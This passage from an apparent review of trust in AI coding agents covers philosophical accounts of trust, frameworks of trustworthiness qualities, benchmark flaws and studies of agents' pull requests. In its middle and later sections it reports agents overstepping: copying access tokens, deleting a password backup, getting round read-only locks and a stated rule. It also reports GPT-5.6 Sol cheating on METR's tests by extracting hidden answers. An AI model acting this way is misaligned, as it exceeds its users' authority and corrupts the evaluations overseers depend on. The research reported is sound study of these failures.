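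Other defenders attribute a weak form of agency to AI. Georg Starke and colleagues use Bruno Latour's example of the Berlin key, which a resident can't remove without locking the door. Because the key helps to enforce the rule about locking up, they count it as a minimal agent, and they argue that an AI system can be one too. But if even a key has this kind of agency, it doesn't seem to explain why anyone would trust software but only rely on a key. Durán and Pozzi also doubt that such weak agency can support expectations of responsibility.

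Andrea Ferrario and colleagues describe trust without appealing to agency or obligation. They say a doctor has "simple trust" in a medical AI when she relies on it without monitoring it, whether or not she considers it trustworthy overall. Durán and Pozzi ask why this is more than reliance. People can rely on a bridge for years without inspecting it, so a lack of monitoring doesn't seem to be what turns reliance into trust.

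### What a good record can justify

Durán and Pozzi accept that trust is reliance plus something more. They use "reliance" a little confusingly, for both the user's attitude and the system's reliability. But they usefully recommend establishing whether a system is reliable before asking whether morally loaded trust in it is possible.

To establish reliability they favour computational reliabilism, a view that Durán and Nico Formanek originally developed for computer simulations. According to this view, a belief in a program's output is justified if the process that produced the output is reliable. Nobody has to understand the program's inner workings. Durán and Pozzi group the evidence for reliability under three headings:

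- technical performance, including the methods used to verify and validate the system;
- the scientific knowledge and practices that the system draws on;
- scrutiny by a wider community, as when other researchers dispute a result or try to replicate it.

A reviewer could reason this way about a coding agent. She might accept a patch because the agent has done well on similar code, the tests follow sound engineering practice, and other teams have tried to find fault with its work. She would not need to know how the model arrived at the patch. Durán and Pozzi see this as an advantage over methods that explain a system with a second program, because someone then has to check the second program too.

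They also raise objections to the view. A medical AI with an excellent record might tell one cancer patient that he is healthy. The system would still count as reliable, but it is not obvious whether his doctors may keep relying on it. The payment failure raises the same question, and the answer depends on whether the team describes the process as writing patches or as writing payment patches. Suppose the agent has written 1,000 patches, of which 980 were correct, but 3 of the 10 that involved payments failed. Its success rate is 98 per cent overall and 70 per cent on payment code. The second figure is more relevant to the next payment patch, but it rests on so few cases that the true rate could easily be much higher or lower. Under computational reliabilism, the team should look at the agent's record, but the theory does not specify which part of the record to use.

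Another difficulty is where to set the threshold for reliability. Durán and Pozzi define a reliable algorithm as one whose outputs have scientific value "more often than not". A coding agent that got 51 patches right out of 100 might meet this definition, but no sensible shop would let it work on its checkout code. They add that reliability comes in degrees, so the definition is best read as a minimum. They also warn that when only a few indicators are available, those few can have too much influence, as test results tend to when a team has nothing else to judge the agent by.

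One of their examples shows that a high success rate can also be irrelevant. Researchers reported that a neural network could identify criminals from photographs of faces with about 95 per cent accuracy. Durán and Pozzi say that even if the network is reliable, a judge should not trust its output, because sentencing someone for the shape of his face would violate his rights. They also mention that the network can't have good intentions, but this seems less important, because good intentions wouldn't make the sentence fair. Similarly, an agent might fix failed payments by storing every customer's full card number. Its record of resolved issues would look excellent because it wouldn't include the harm this caused.

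*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to AI agents that seek out and produce knowledge. The researchers, who work at Google, set aside whether such agents really have beliefs or intentions and concentrate on their effects. They hold that an AI system can produce justified outputs without understanding the truth, provided that it tracks the truth reliably. They require trustworthy agents to show competence, falsifiability and "epistemically virtuous" behaviour. Ryan could accept all these requirements and still call the resulting agent only reliable, so a company can set demanding standards without settling the dispute. Google sells AI agents, so Metzinger's suspicion about motives applies to it too, and the standards will mean more if outsiders can check them.

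### Trust in the people behind the agent

Margit Sutrop argued in 2019 that talk of trust in AI is really about the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it. Joanna Bryson had taken a similar position in 2018. She regards AI as a set of software development techniques, and warned that malicious companies would blame a system's "autonomy" to escape liability. Ryan agrees that trust belongs with people and perhaps organisations. He says that someone buying at an eBay auction relies on the website to work and trusts the company to deal with fraud.

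This describes the customers' position well. They trusted the shop with their card details, and the shop can admit the mistake, refund the money and change how it works.

Durán and Pozzi object that developers can't always foresee what an adaptive system will do. This limits what developers can honestly promise, but they still have to take care. A vendor that can't predict how its agent will handle payment code can tell its customers so. If a shop that uses the agent then lets it change payment code without review, the vendor has kept its word, and the shop's customers have a complaint against the shop.

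A more serious limitation is that a team can't rely on trust in the makers to decide which work to give the agent. A vendor's honesty doesn't determine whether its agent is good at payment code, so the team has to judge the vendor and the agent separately, using different evidence. Many agents also have more than one maker, because one company trains the model, another builds the harness, and the customer's own staff decide on permissions.

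Philosophers also disagree about whether people can trust an organisation itself or only its members. Suppose a sales engineer promises the shop that the vendor will give notice before it replaces the model, and then she leaves. If the promise was only hers, the shop has lost its assurance, but if the vendor made it through her, her successors have to keep it.

Baltes and colleagues describe research that looks for evidence of trustworthiness beyond the software. Arianna Manzini and colleagues, for example, want evidence from an assistant's design, the practices of the organisation that develops it, and external oversight. This partly answers the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, which asks in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* whether the AI, the people behind it or some combination is supposed to be trustworthy. A combination is reasonable as long as nobody treats one kind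 of evidence as a substitute for another. An audit of the vendor's staff training gives very little evidence about whether the next payment patch will work.

### Which disagreements matter in practice

AlgorithmWatch also asks what "trustworthy" adds to "reliable". Sometimes it adds nothing. One of the shop's developers might agree with Ryan and another with Simion and Kelp, while both want tests for repeated payments and want to stop the agent from merging payment code until its record improves. If one calls the agent "not reliable enough" and the other calls it "not trustworthy enough", they have no reason to argue. Either word can even cover the demand that the agent store no card numbers and write truthful descriptions, since a team can rely on the agent for these things too.

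Bryson's worry about blame, however, concerns the effects of using the word "trustworthy". Researchers could test it by giving two groups the same account of the double charges, calling the agent "trustworthy" in one version and "reliable" in the other, and asking who was at fault. If the word "trustworthy" led people to excuse the vendor, companies would have a good reason to avoid it, even if Simion and Kelp are right about what it means.

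The positions also lead teams to focus on different things. Someone who accepts the function-based view will want the team to write down what the agent is for, including whose interests it must protect, before testing it. A reliabilist will want separate records for separate kinds of work. Someone who places trust in the makers will look at contracts, audits and the vendor's past conduct. A team can do all of this, so it usually doesn't have to choose a theory.

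A shop may have to decide whether a reliable record is enough when it considers whether to stop reviewing an AI agent's changes. Suppose the agent gets 999 of 1,000 payment patches right, but nobody at the vendor or the shop will take responsibility for the one that fails. A strict reliabilist could say that the record justifies merging the next patch without review. Someone who thinks trust belongs with people would refuse, however good the record was. Refusing seems right for payment code, because customers who are charged twice need somebody to put things right, and the agent's success with other patches doesn't give them that. For a typo on the help pages, the record is probably enough.

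## Which qualities make an agent trustworthy, and how do they combine?

A company that lets an agent work on its payment code needs more from it than a good track record. Aleti and colleagues name more than twenty qualities that help justify relying on an agent. They fall into four dimensions: technical quality, transparency and accountability, epistemic humility, and societal and ethical alignment.

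Technical quality starts with correctness (the code does what it should) and reliability (the agent keeps delivering acceptable results over time). It also covers speed, cost, robustness (correct behaviour under bad input or heavy load), reproducibility, and maintainability (how easily someone can later change the agent's code without breaking it). An agent is transparent and accountable if people can understand its decisions, trace a result back to the inputs and model behind it, and get a justification suited to whoever is asking. It has epistemic humility if it recognises and communicates its uncertainty, limits and possible biases.

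Societal and ethical alignment is the most varied of the four. It includes fairness, privacy, legal compliance, representative data, teamwork, cultural sensitivity, sustainability and effects on society.

Cost seems to bear on trust when the agent hides it or runs up a bill that nobody agreed to. Charging too much makes a locksmith unaffordable, but it doesn't make him untrustworthy. Aleti and colleagues take a broader view, arguing that an agent that is correct but far too slow or expensive may still be untrustworthy in practice.

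### Four other lists

Aleti and colleagues drew their dimensions from earlier work on trustworthy AI and on software quality. Their vision paper presents no data, and they say the list isn't exhaustive. Other researchers have divided the subject differently.

Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, sort the factors that influence trust into those specific to the model and those centred on the user. They searched five databases, found 4,472 candidate papers, and ended up with 18 on trust in language models for software engineering. They added 70 papers from the wider literature on trust and surveyed 25 practitioners.

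*Trustworthy AI Teammates for Software Engineering* (Melo, 2026) requires an agent to draw on evidence from the whole life of the project, explain its changes in engineering terms, and work with other agents in ways that people can inspect and interrupt. In an invented example, refunds fail after a recent change to a payment service. A good teammate would look beyond the open file to the failing test and the earlier change that caused the fault. It would also check the project's rule against storing money as floating-point numbers, which can introduce rounding errors, because a fix that broke the rule might still pass the test.

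*Make Your Tools Sparkle with Trust* (Johnson, Bird and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 18 engineers, 12 of them at Microsoft, about what affects their trust in software tools. It sorts their answers into personal, interaction, control, system and expectation factors. Some of the answers, such as correctness, are good reasons to rely on a tool, but others, such as a polished appearance or having helped to build the tool, are much weaker.

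Marchal and colleagues list falsifiability as one of their three conditions. They mean that an agent should present its claims so that others can prove them wrong, for instance by stating what would invalidate a conclusion. The epistemic virtues they ask for include truthfulness, humility and a willingness to revise beliefs.

| List | Main headings | How the researchers derived it |
|---|---|---|
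| Aleti and colleagues | Technical quality; transparency and accountability; epistemic humility; societal and ethical alignment | Conceptual, from earlier work on trustworthy AI and software quality |
| Khati and colleagues | Model-specific factors; user-centric factors | Review of 88 papers and a survey of 25 practitioners |
| Melo | Lifecycle-aware context; principled explainability; agentic collaboration | Conceptual synthesis of recent studies |
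| Johnson and colleagues | Personal; interaction; control; system; expectations | Interviews with 18 engineers |
| Marchal and colleagues | Competence; falsifiability; epistemically virtuous behaviour | Normative argument from epistemology and AI ethics |

Most of the lists include some form of competence and some way of checking the agent's work. The lists are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. For example, Aleti and colleagues cite Khati and colleagues, and several of the researchers draw on the same literature on trustworthy AI.

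To validate a list of qualities, researchers would have to score a number of agents on it and then find out whether the high scorers served their users better. Melo describes the requirements as "testable proposals rather than validated results", and this is true of the conceptual lists in general. Interviews and surveys don't provide this validation either. Johnson and colleagues asked engineers to recall their experiences and gave them no tasks, so the answers are evidence of what engineers think affects their trust, but not of whether it should.

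### Is any one quality necessary?

Aleti and colleagues hold that no single dimension is both necessary and sufficient for trustworthiness. They also say that an agent can't count as trustworthy if it is frequently wrong, which suggests that correctness is necessary. The two claims are consistent because correctness can be necessary without being sufficient.

But the claim that no single dimension is sufficient for trustworthiness is very weak. If correctness and privacy are both necessary, and an agent can have either without the other, then neither is sufficient. Someone could accept the claim whether they thought every dimension was indispensable or none was, so it gives a team almost no help in choosing an agent.

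Elsewhere they set a stricter standard, calling performance and cost necessary, humility necessary to avoid misuse, and fairness and privacy essential. Taken literally, this means that a bad enough failing in any one of these disqualifies an agent. But they also say that trustworthiness comes from how the qualities combine in a given context, which suggests that strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another.

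Even correctness isn't necessary in every arrangement. If an agent writes mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification, and a checking program rejects every invalid proof, the team could use the proofs that pass even if the agent fails nine times in ten. In that case, the agent and the checker together deserve reliance. Most software has no such checker because nobody has written down everything the program should do, so the agent itself still needs to be correct.

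Another problem is that the definition of an AI software engineer already requires collaboration, respect for human values and support for accountability. Aleti and colleagues include much the same things among their dimensions of trustworthiness, so part of the framework repeats the definition. The simplest fix is to apply the dimensions to all coding agents and use "engineer" only to describe the range of work an agent does. Alternatively, the definition could set a minimum and the dimensions could measure how far an agent exceeds it, but then someone has to define that minimum.

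### Ethical alignment and authorised scope

Ethical alignment can refer to the software an agent produces or to how the agent behaves while producing it. An agent might build a checkout page that blind customers can't use, which is a fault in the product. Or it might build a good page but read customers' records while doing so, without need or permission. A review of the finished code could catch the inaccessible page but would probably not reveal that the agent had read the records.

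Staying within authorised scope is part of conduct. None of the five lists gives it a separate heading, although it fits under integrity in Mayer and colleagues' model, and Aleti and colleagues mention respect for organisational constraints. It deserves more prominence because an agent can exceed its authority while doing exactly the task it was given.

A report by OpenAI suggests that an agent can have ability but lack integrity. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) cites the company's finding that its model GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes went beyond what users had authorised in order to keep a task running. In one case, the user had only asked the model to keep a job alive, but when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it. A measure based only on finished jobs might have counted this as a success.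 OpenAI found such cases by monitoring its internal traffic, which outsiders can't examine, so independent researchers need their own measurements.

### How often coding agents exceed their instructions

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides such measurements. It defines an action as overeager if the user didn't authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a place listed in advance as sensitive, such as a folder of login keys. Planning an action without carrying it out doesn't count.

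In one test scenario, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the passwords for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four products tested destroyed the backup.

The full benchmark has 500 scenarios, and Qu and colleagues ran about 7,500 trials. The table gives the percentage of runs with at least one overeager action for three language models, each in four harnesses, along with how often each harness completed the task.

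| Harness | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 69.9 |
| Codex CLI | 5.4 | 6.6 | 13.5 | 73.5 |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4 | 10.0 | 13.1 | 71.6 |
| OpenHands | 1.1 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 74.8 |

Task completion hardly varies across these products, but the rate of overeager actions runs from 0.2 to 27.7 per cent, so a team that compared only finished tasks would miss the difference. The same model, Sonnet 4.6, overstepped in 1.1 per cent of runs in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, and in 27.7 per cent in Claude Code with its permission checks switched off. Much of what looks like an agent's integrity may therefore come from the harness. OpenHands also completed the most tasks, so its caution did not obviously reduce completion. However, Qu and colleagues left its timed-out runs out of the overeager rates.

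These percentages don't show how often agents overstep in ordinary work, because Qu and colleagues built every scenario to contain a temptation. A person who rechecked 50 runs also found that about a quarter of those flagged by the automatic judge were false alarms, all in one type of scenario, and that the judge had missed no real cases.

The prompt's wording also mattered. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Claude Code running GLM-4.6 never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, but did so in 17.1 per cent of runs when it didn't. The difference was only 2.6 percentage points in the main benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied.

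Capable models can often recognise an artificial test and behave better in it, so Lim and Neo worked from real sessions instead. They took 100 recorded sessions between developers and a coding agent, cut each one off partway, and had another language model play the user for up to three more exchanges. They did this with three recent models in three situations, for a total of 900 audits.

On a scale from 1 to 10, average overeagerness was between 1.38 and 1.53, and about seven audits in ten got the lowest score. The situation mattered far more than the model:

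- When a colleague's login lay in a nearby file and the agent's own had failed, the models used the colleague's in 1 to 6 per cent of audits.
- When the user only asked questions, they edited files anyway in 6 to 31 per cent.
- When a file they needed to change was read-only, they got round the lock in 87 to 94 per cent.

The figure for the colleague's login is low partly because the agent never came across the login in some audits. The figure for questions may overstate the problem. A human checker disagreed with the judge in 3 of 10 cases, because the agent had changed only comments or documents. A read-only file might be a deliberate safeguard or just a wrong setting.

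Lim and Neo tested that last possibility by adding a project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped doing this completely. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, still broke the rule in 13 of 100 audits. In one, it called the rule a "hard constraint" and then wrote "I need to work around it", so ignorance of the user's wishes can't explain what it did. Moonshot's report on the model also describes it as excessively proactive.

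Marchal and colleagues recommend giving an agent access only to what its task requires, with human approval for anything more. This would reduce how much the team has to depend on the agent's integrity, though it wouldn't improve that integrity.

### Three ways to combine the scores

Suppose a team scores two agents from 0 to 1 on each of the four dimensions. Agent X gets 0.9 on three and 0.1 on the fourth, while Agent Y gets 0.7 on all four. Aleti and colleagues give no formula for combining such scores, and the obvious formulas give conflicting results.

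| Rule | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Product | 0.07 | 0.24 |

The mean lets strengths offset weaknesses, so the agents tie. The minimum counts only each agent's worst dimension, which puts Y far ahead. The product also favours Y, but it has a clear meaning only if each score is the probability that a patch is free of one kind of fault, and the kinds of fault are independent. Then X would produce a faultless patch 7 per cent of the time and Y 24 per cent. A transparency score is hard to interpret as a probability of this sort. The product also shrinks as dimensions are added, so an agent with 0.9 on each of ten dimensions would get only 0.35.

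Some kind of mean is reasonable for a prototype. Suppose a developer wants a mock-up of a new checkout page, with invented customers, on a machine that has no access to the shop's systems. She will delete it on Friday. She cares mostly about whether it works, so she gives technical quality a weight of 0.7 and the other dimensions 0.1 each. If X's weak point is transparency, it scores 0.82 and beats Y's 0.70, but if its weak point is technical quality, it scores only 0.34. An unweighted mean would give X the same score in both cases.

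Averaging is a mistake for a payment system, because strengths elsewhere don't make up for charging customers twice or leaking their card numbers. Taking the minimum rightly rules out X, but it doesn't show that Y is good enough, because 0.7 may be far too low for payments on every dimension. The shop would do better to set a separate threshold for each dimension and reject any agent that falls below any of them. If both agents fail, neither should change payment code unsupervised.

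Separate floors also work without a common scale across dimensions, which nobody has established. The shop only has to compare each score with a limit on the same dimension. Using a mean requires assuming that 0.1 more transparency offsets a fixed amount of correctness, and even using the minimum requires assuming that 0.7 on one dimension is better than 0.1 on another.

The mean also depends on how someone draws up the list. If X's weak point is ethical alignment, and the team splits that into fairness, privacy, legal compliance and authorised scope and scores each at 0.1, X's mean falls from 0.70 to 0.44 even though the agent has not changed. This could easily happen, since the rival lists already vary between two, three and five headings.

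All of these rules, including floors, assume that more of a good quality never makes an agent less trustworthy. That assumption can fail when an agent doesn't stay within its authorised scope, because extra ability can then make it more dangerous. In one of the audits by Lim and Neo, Kimi K3 tried six ways round a locked file, where a less able agent might have given up after the first. It therefore makes sense to check scope before giving any credit for skill. This applies to prototypes as well. If the developer builds her mock-up on her everyday laptop, with the shop's passwords in the next folder, an agent that tidies too eagerly can damage a live system.

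## How good is the work, and how can anyone tell?

An agent that stays within its authorised scope can still write bad code. A team has to measure several parts of technical quality, because an agent can do well on one and badly on another. Aleti and colleagues include security (the code resists misuse and attack), and they count developer time, computing, money and environmental impact as costs.

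| Part | Usual measure | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Share of patches that pass tests or expert review | Requirements that nobody wrote a test for |
| Reliability | Success rate over repeated runs of the same task | Tasks unlike the repeated ones |
| Robustness | Tests with malformed input or simulated traffic | Conditions that nobody thought to try |
| Security | Scanners for known weaknesses; attempted attacks | Weaknesses peculiar to one program |
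| Maintainability | Later fixes and reverts; complexity; experiments in which developers modify the code | Bad code that nobody has needed to touch |
| Cost | Total spending per merged change | Repairs that come after the accounts close |

Running the model can be a small part of the cost of a merged patch. Suppose an agent writes ten patches at 2 euros each, and a developer who costs 60 euros an hour spends 20 minutes reviewing each one. The total is 220 euros. If she merges four patches, each one costs 55 euros, including 5 for the model.

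### One success and five successes

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of independent attempts at a task. Over five attempts, a vendor could truthfully quote either the probability that it succeeds every time, about 33 per cent (0.8⁵), or the probability that it succeeds at least once, 99.97 per cent (1 − 0.2⁵).

Researchers call the second kind of figure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts passes the tests. It is a sensible measure if the team has an easy way to pick out a successful attempt. A shop that asks an agent to update its price list every weekday has to use whatever it gets each morning, so the 33 per cent is the more relevant figure. To have an 80 per cent chance of getting through all five weekdays without a failure, the shop would need an agent that succeeds about 95.6 per cent of the time.

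The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but they may not be. An agent that averages 80 per cent over 100 tasks might solve 80 of them every time and the other 20 never. It would succeed five times in a row on 80 per cent of the tasks, and the team could learn which tasks not to give it. One run per task can't distinguish this agent from one that has an 80 per cent chance on every task, so a benchmark score from single runs is weak evidence of reliability.

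### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, takes its problems from issues that developers have already resolved in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix. The benchmark then applies the agent's patch and runs two sets of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The other set passed on the old code and should still pass if the patch hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

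If the delivery bug were a SWE-bench problem, the first set might contain a basket of exactly 50 euros and the second might contain baskets of 49 and 51. An agent that corrected the checkout but left the old rule in the invoicing module would pass. The developer wrote the tests to check her own fix and had no reason to anticipate every incomplete fix someone else might write. A correct patch can also fail if the tests depend on a detail of her solution.

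In 2024 OpenAI tried to remove the bad problems from SWE-bench. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and the 500 that passed became SWE-bench Verified. The research organisation Epoch AI later estimated that only 5 to 10 per cent of those 500 were flawed.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. In 35.5 per cent of the 138, the tests required a particular implementation. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that were missing from the description.

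The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it chose because its model had trouble solving them. That amounts to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16 per cent, and nobody audited the problems OpenAI left out in the same way.

These flaws make scores too low, but OpenAI also found that scores may be too high, because models can learn the public problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, all from late 2025, could each reproduce parts of some problems or solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

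It later withdrew that recommendation. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4 per cent) to be broken, and human engineers judged 249 (34.1 per cent) to be. The problem the engineers found most often, in 9.4 per cent of all tasks, was tests that checked too little and so let incomplete fixes pass.

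That leaves 24.7 per cent of tasks with a different main problem, according to the engineers, mostly tests or instructions that hindered a correct solution. A model that failed all of these tasks could score at most 75.3 per cent, but the best models had reached 80.3 per cent, so they must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing what the tests checked for or because they had seen the solutions. OpenAI found evidence of memorised solutions in SWE-bench Pro, though much less than in the older benchmark.

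### Would maintainers merge the patches that pass?

Even without such flaws, the tests would cover only part of what a project wants from a patch. METR (2026), a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, therefore asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by AI models. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in 2024, to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

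METR also gave the maintainers 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted only 68 per cent of them, so maintainers' decisions are noisy too. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34 per cent into a score of 50. Even then, the maintainers' scores averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic ones, and METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass automatic grading.

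Some rejected patches only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't fix the issue, even though they passed every test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, so the newest models might do better than these results suggest. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. METR therefore treats the gap as a warning about benchmark scores, not as a limit on what agents can do.

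### Ability, conduct and GPT-5.6 Sol

An agent can also pass a test by exploiting it. METR (2026) encountered this in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that OpenAI had found exceeding its users' authority. METR wanted to estimate the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

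METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness. In one task, its intermediate submissions included code it had hidden to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these attempts.

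| Scoring of cheating attempts | Time horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the test is reliable |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, so it was not a neutral compromise.

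An agent's score can vary widely depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 properly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent if the evaluator leaves those tasks out. If the agent had tried honestly on all 100, it would have solved between 50 and 70, but the evaluator can't tell from the results how many.

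Which figure to use depends on the question. Someone worried about what the agent could do if it tried should allow for the possibility of 70 good patches. A team that plans to use the agent as it is should expect 50, because a patch that only fools the tests is no use to it. The team should also expect trouble from the other 20 patches, which are 29 per cent of the 70 that pass, because its tests will catch honest failures but won't catch these.

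It makes sense to report separately how often an agent succeeds within the rules and how often it breaks them, because readers can't tell from a single score whether a new version has become more skilled or only more willing to cheat. The rate of rule-breaking also needs careful interpretation. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how much a model cheats, and it warns that a future model with fewer visible lapses might only have learned to avoid detection.

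OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also says nobody should regard the arrangement as formal oversight.

### How often projects accept agents' pull requests

Real projects have no hidden answers for an agent to find, so researchers have also studied what happens to the pull requests agents submit to them. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) introduced AIDev, a collection of 456,535 pull requests by five coding agents on the code-hosting site GitHub. They compared the 7,122 that went to popular projects with 6,618 human pull requests to the same projects. The data end in June 2025, so they cover the first months of several of these products.

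| Author | Accepted (%) | Rejected (%) | Accepted, out of those decided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 76.8 | 16.1 | 82.7 |
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3 | 21.3 | 75.4 |
| Claude Code | 52.5 | 32.7 | 61.6 |
| Cursor | 51.4 | 21.5 | 70.5 |
| Devin | 48.9 | 48.4 | 50.3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2 | 32.1 | 54.3 |

Li and colleagues emphasise the first column, which makes some agents look worse than they were because it includes undecided pull requests. Almost 30 per cent of Copilot's were neither accepted nor rejected, presumably because they were still open. The last column, calculated from the other two, leaves these out and moves Copilot ahead of Devin. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which uses a larger sample from AIDev, also counts only closed pull requests and finds that projects merged 76.8 per cent of the agents' and 82.8 per cent of the humans'. The gap between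 agents and humans is smaller in this sample, probably because Codex contributed a larger share of it.

Acceptance is only a rough measure of quality. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) examined 64 characteristics of pull requests and found that the submitter's characteristics were the strongest predictors of whether a project merged them. Many rejections also have little to do with bad code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) describes research that found abandoned reviews and duplicated work among the main causes, along with failing builds and tests. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) reports another study that found clear agent failures in only 35.7 per cent of rejected pull requests. It also cites a finding that 61.4 per cent of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, so acceptance doesn't show that somebody checked the code.

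### What happens after the merge

If a patch was bad, someone will probably have to fix or remove it later. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues looked for such fixes within 30 days of a merge, and had people and a language model check that each one corrected the earlier change. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) counted reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) over 90 days. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 projects.

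| Study | Period of the code | Outcome | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | First half of 2025 | Pull requests with a confirmed fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Kraishan | December 2024 to July 2025 | Pull requests reverted within 90 days | Codex 6.1%; Devin 14.5%; others 10.5–12.5% | 11.5% |
| Xia and Miller | May 2025 to May 2026 | Lines changed by a bug fix within 180 days | 4.0% | 2.7% |

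Takerngsaksiri and colleagues made the cleanest comparison. Within the same projects, the odds that an agent's change needed a fix were 1.62 times those for a human's change, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.10 to 2.39. But fixes were rare for both groups, and the difference was a little over one pull request in a hundred. When an agent's change was fixed, the same agent opened the fix about 70 per cent of the time, although a person may have noticed the fault and told it to.

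Kraishan's comparison is weaker evidence in Codex's favor than it appears. The human pull requests all came from 810 projects, where the five agents together made 9,750 pull requests. The revert rate for Codex covers 17,756 pull requests, so thousands of them must come from other projects, where reverts may be less common. Kraishan also identified reverts by the wording of later commits (saved sets of changes) to the file each pull request changed most. This method misses rewrites not labeled as reverts and, as he describes it, could count a commit that undid something else in the same file.

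Xia and Miller found that people and agents later changed or deleted agents' lines of code about as often as human lines, but fixed bugs in agents' lines at a 49 per cent higher rate. The results varied widely between projects. For each additional 10 percentage points of changes that a project merged without review, its agents' code needed about 6 per cent more maintenance relative to human code. Review may catch the bugs, or projects that skip it may be careless in other ways too. The models changed rapidly during the year the data cover, and Xia and Miller don't separate the results by model generation.

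In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested how much such results depend on the method. They used 88 defensible analyses to compare how long 854,139 lines of code from 215 AIDev projects lasted. Code from agents that a person supervises, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in many of these analyses and less long in almost none.

The result for Devin, which works more independently, depended on whether the analysis treated changes to different lines as statistically independent. Changes within a project tend to come together, as when a developer reformats a file of 1,000 lines. When each line counted as an independent event, 15 of 22 analyses found that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human code. When the analyses allowed for this clustering, only 3 did, no more than Rahman and colleagues found after shuffling the labels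 at random.

They also challenge Xia and Miller's main finding, because in their own data the result for corrective maintenance depended on how they decided which commits were fixes. Xia and Miller had checked their classifier against one author's labels for 100 commits and found close agreement. The rate of fixes is therefore plausibly higher, especially since Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found something similar with a stricter check, but how much higher is uncertain.

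There is less evidence on newer models. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company until April 2026, a period that includes the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The share of pull requests that the company labelled as written by AI rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent. The rates of reverts and later fixes stayed flat, although each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. If the agents' work had been much worse than the developers', those rates would probably have risen. But the company gave its staff unlimited access to the tools and encouraged them to experiment, so other companies may not do as well.

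### Security and ease of maintenance

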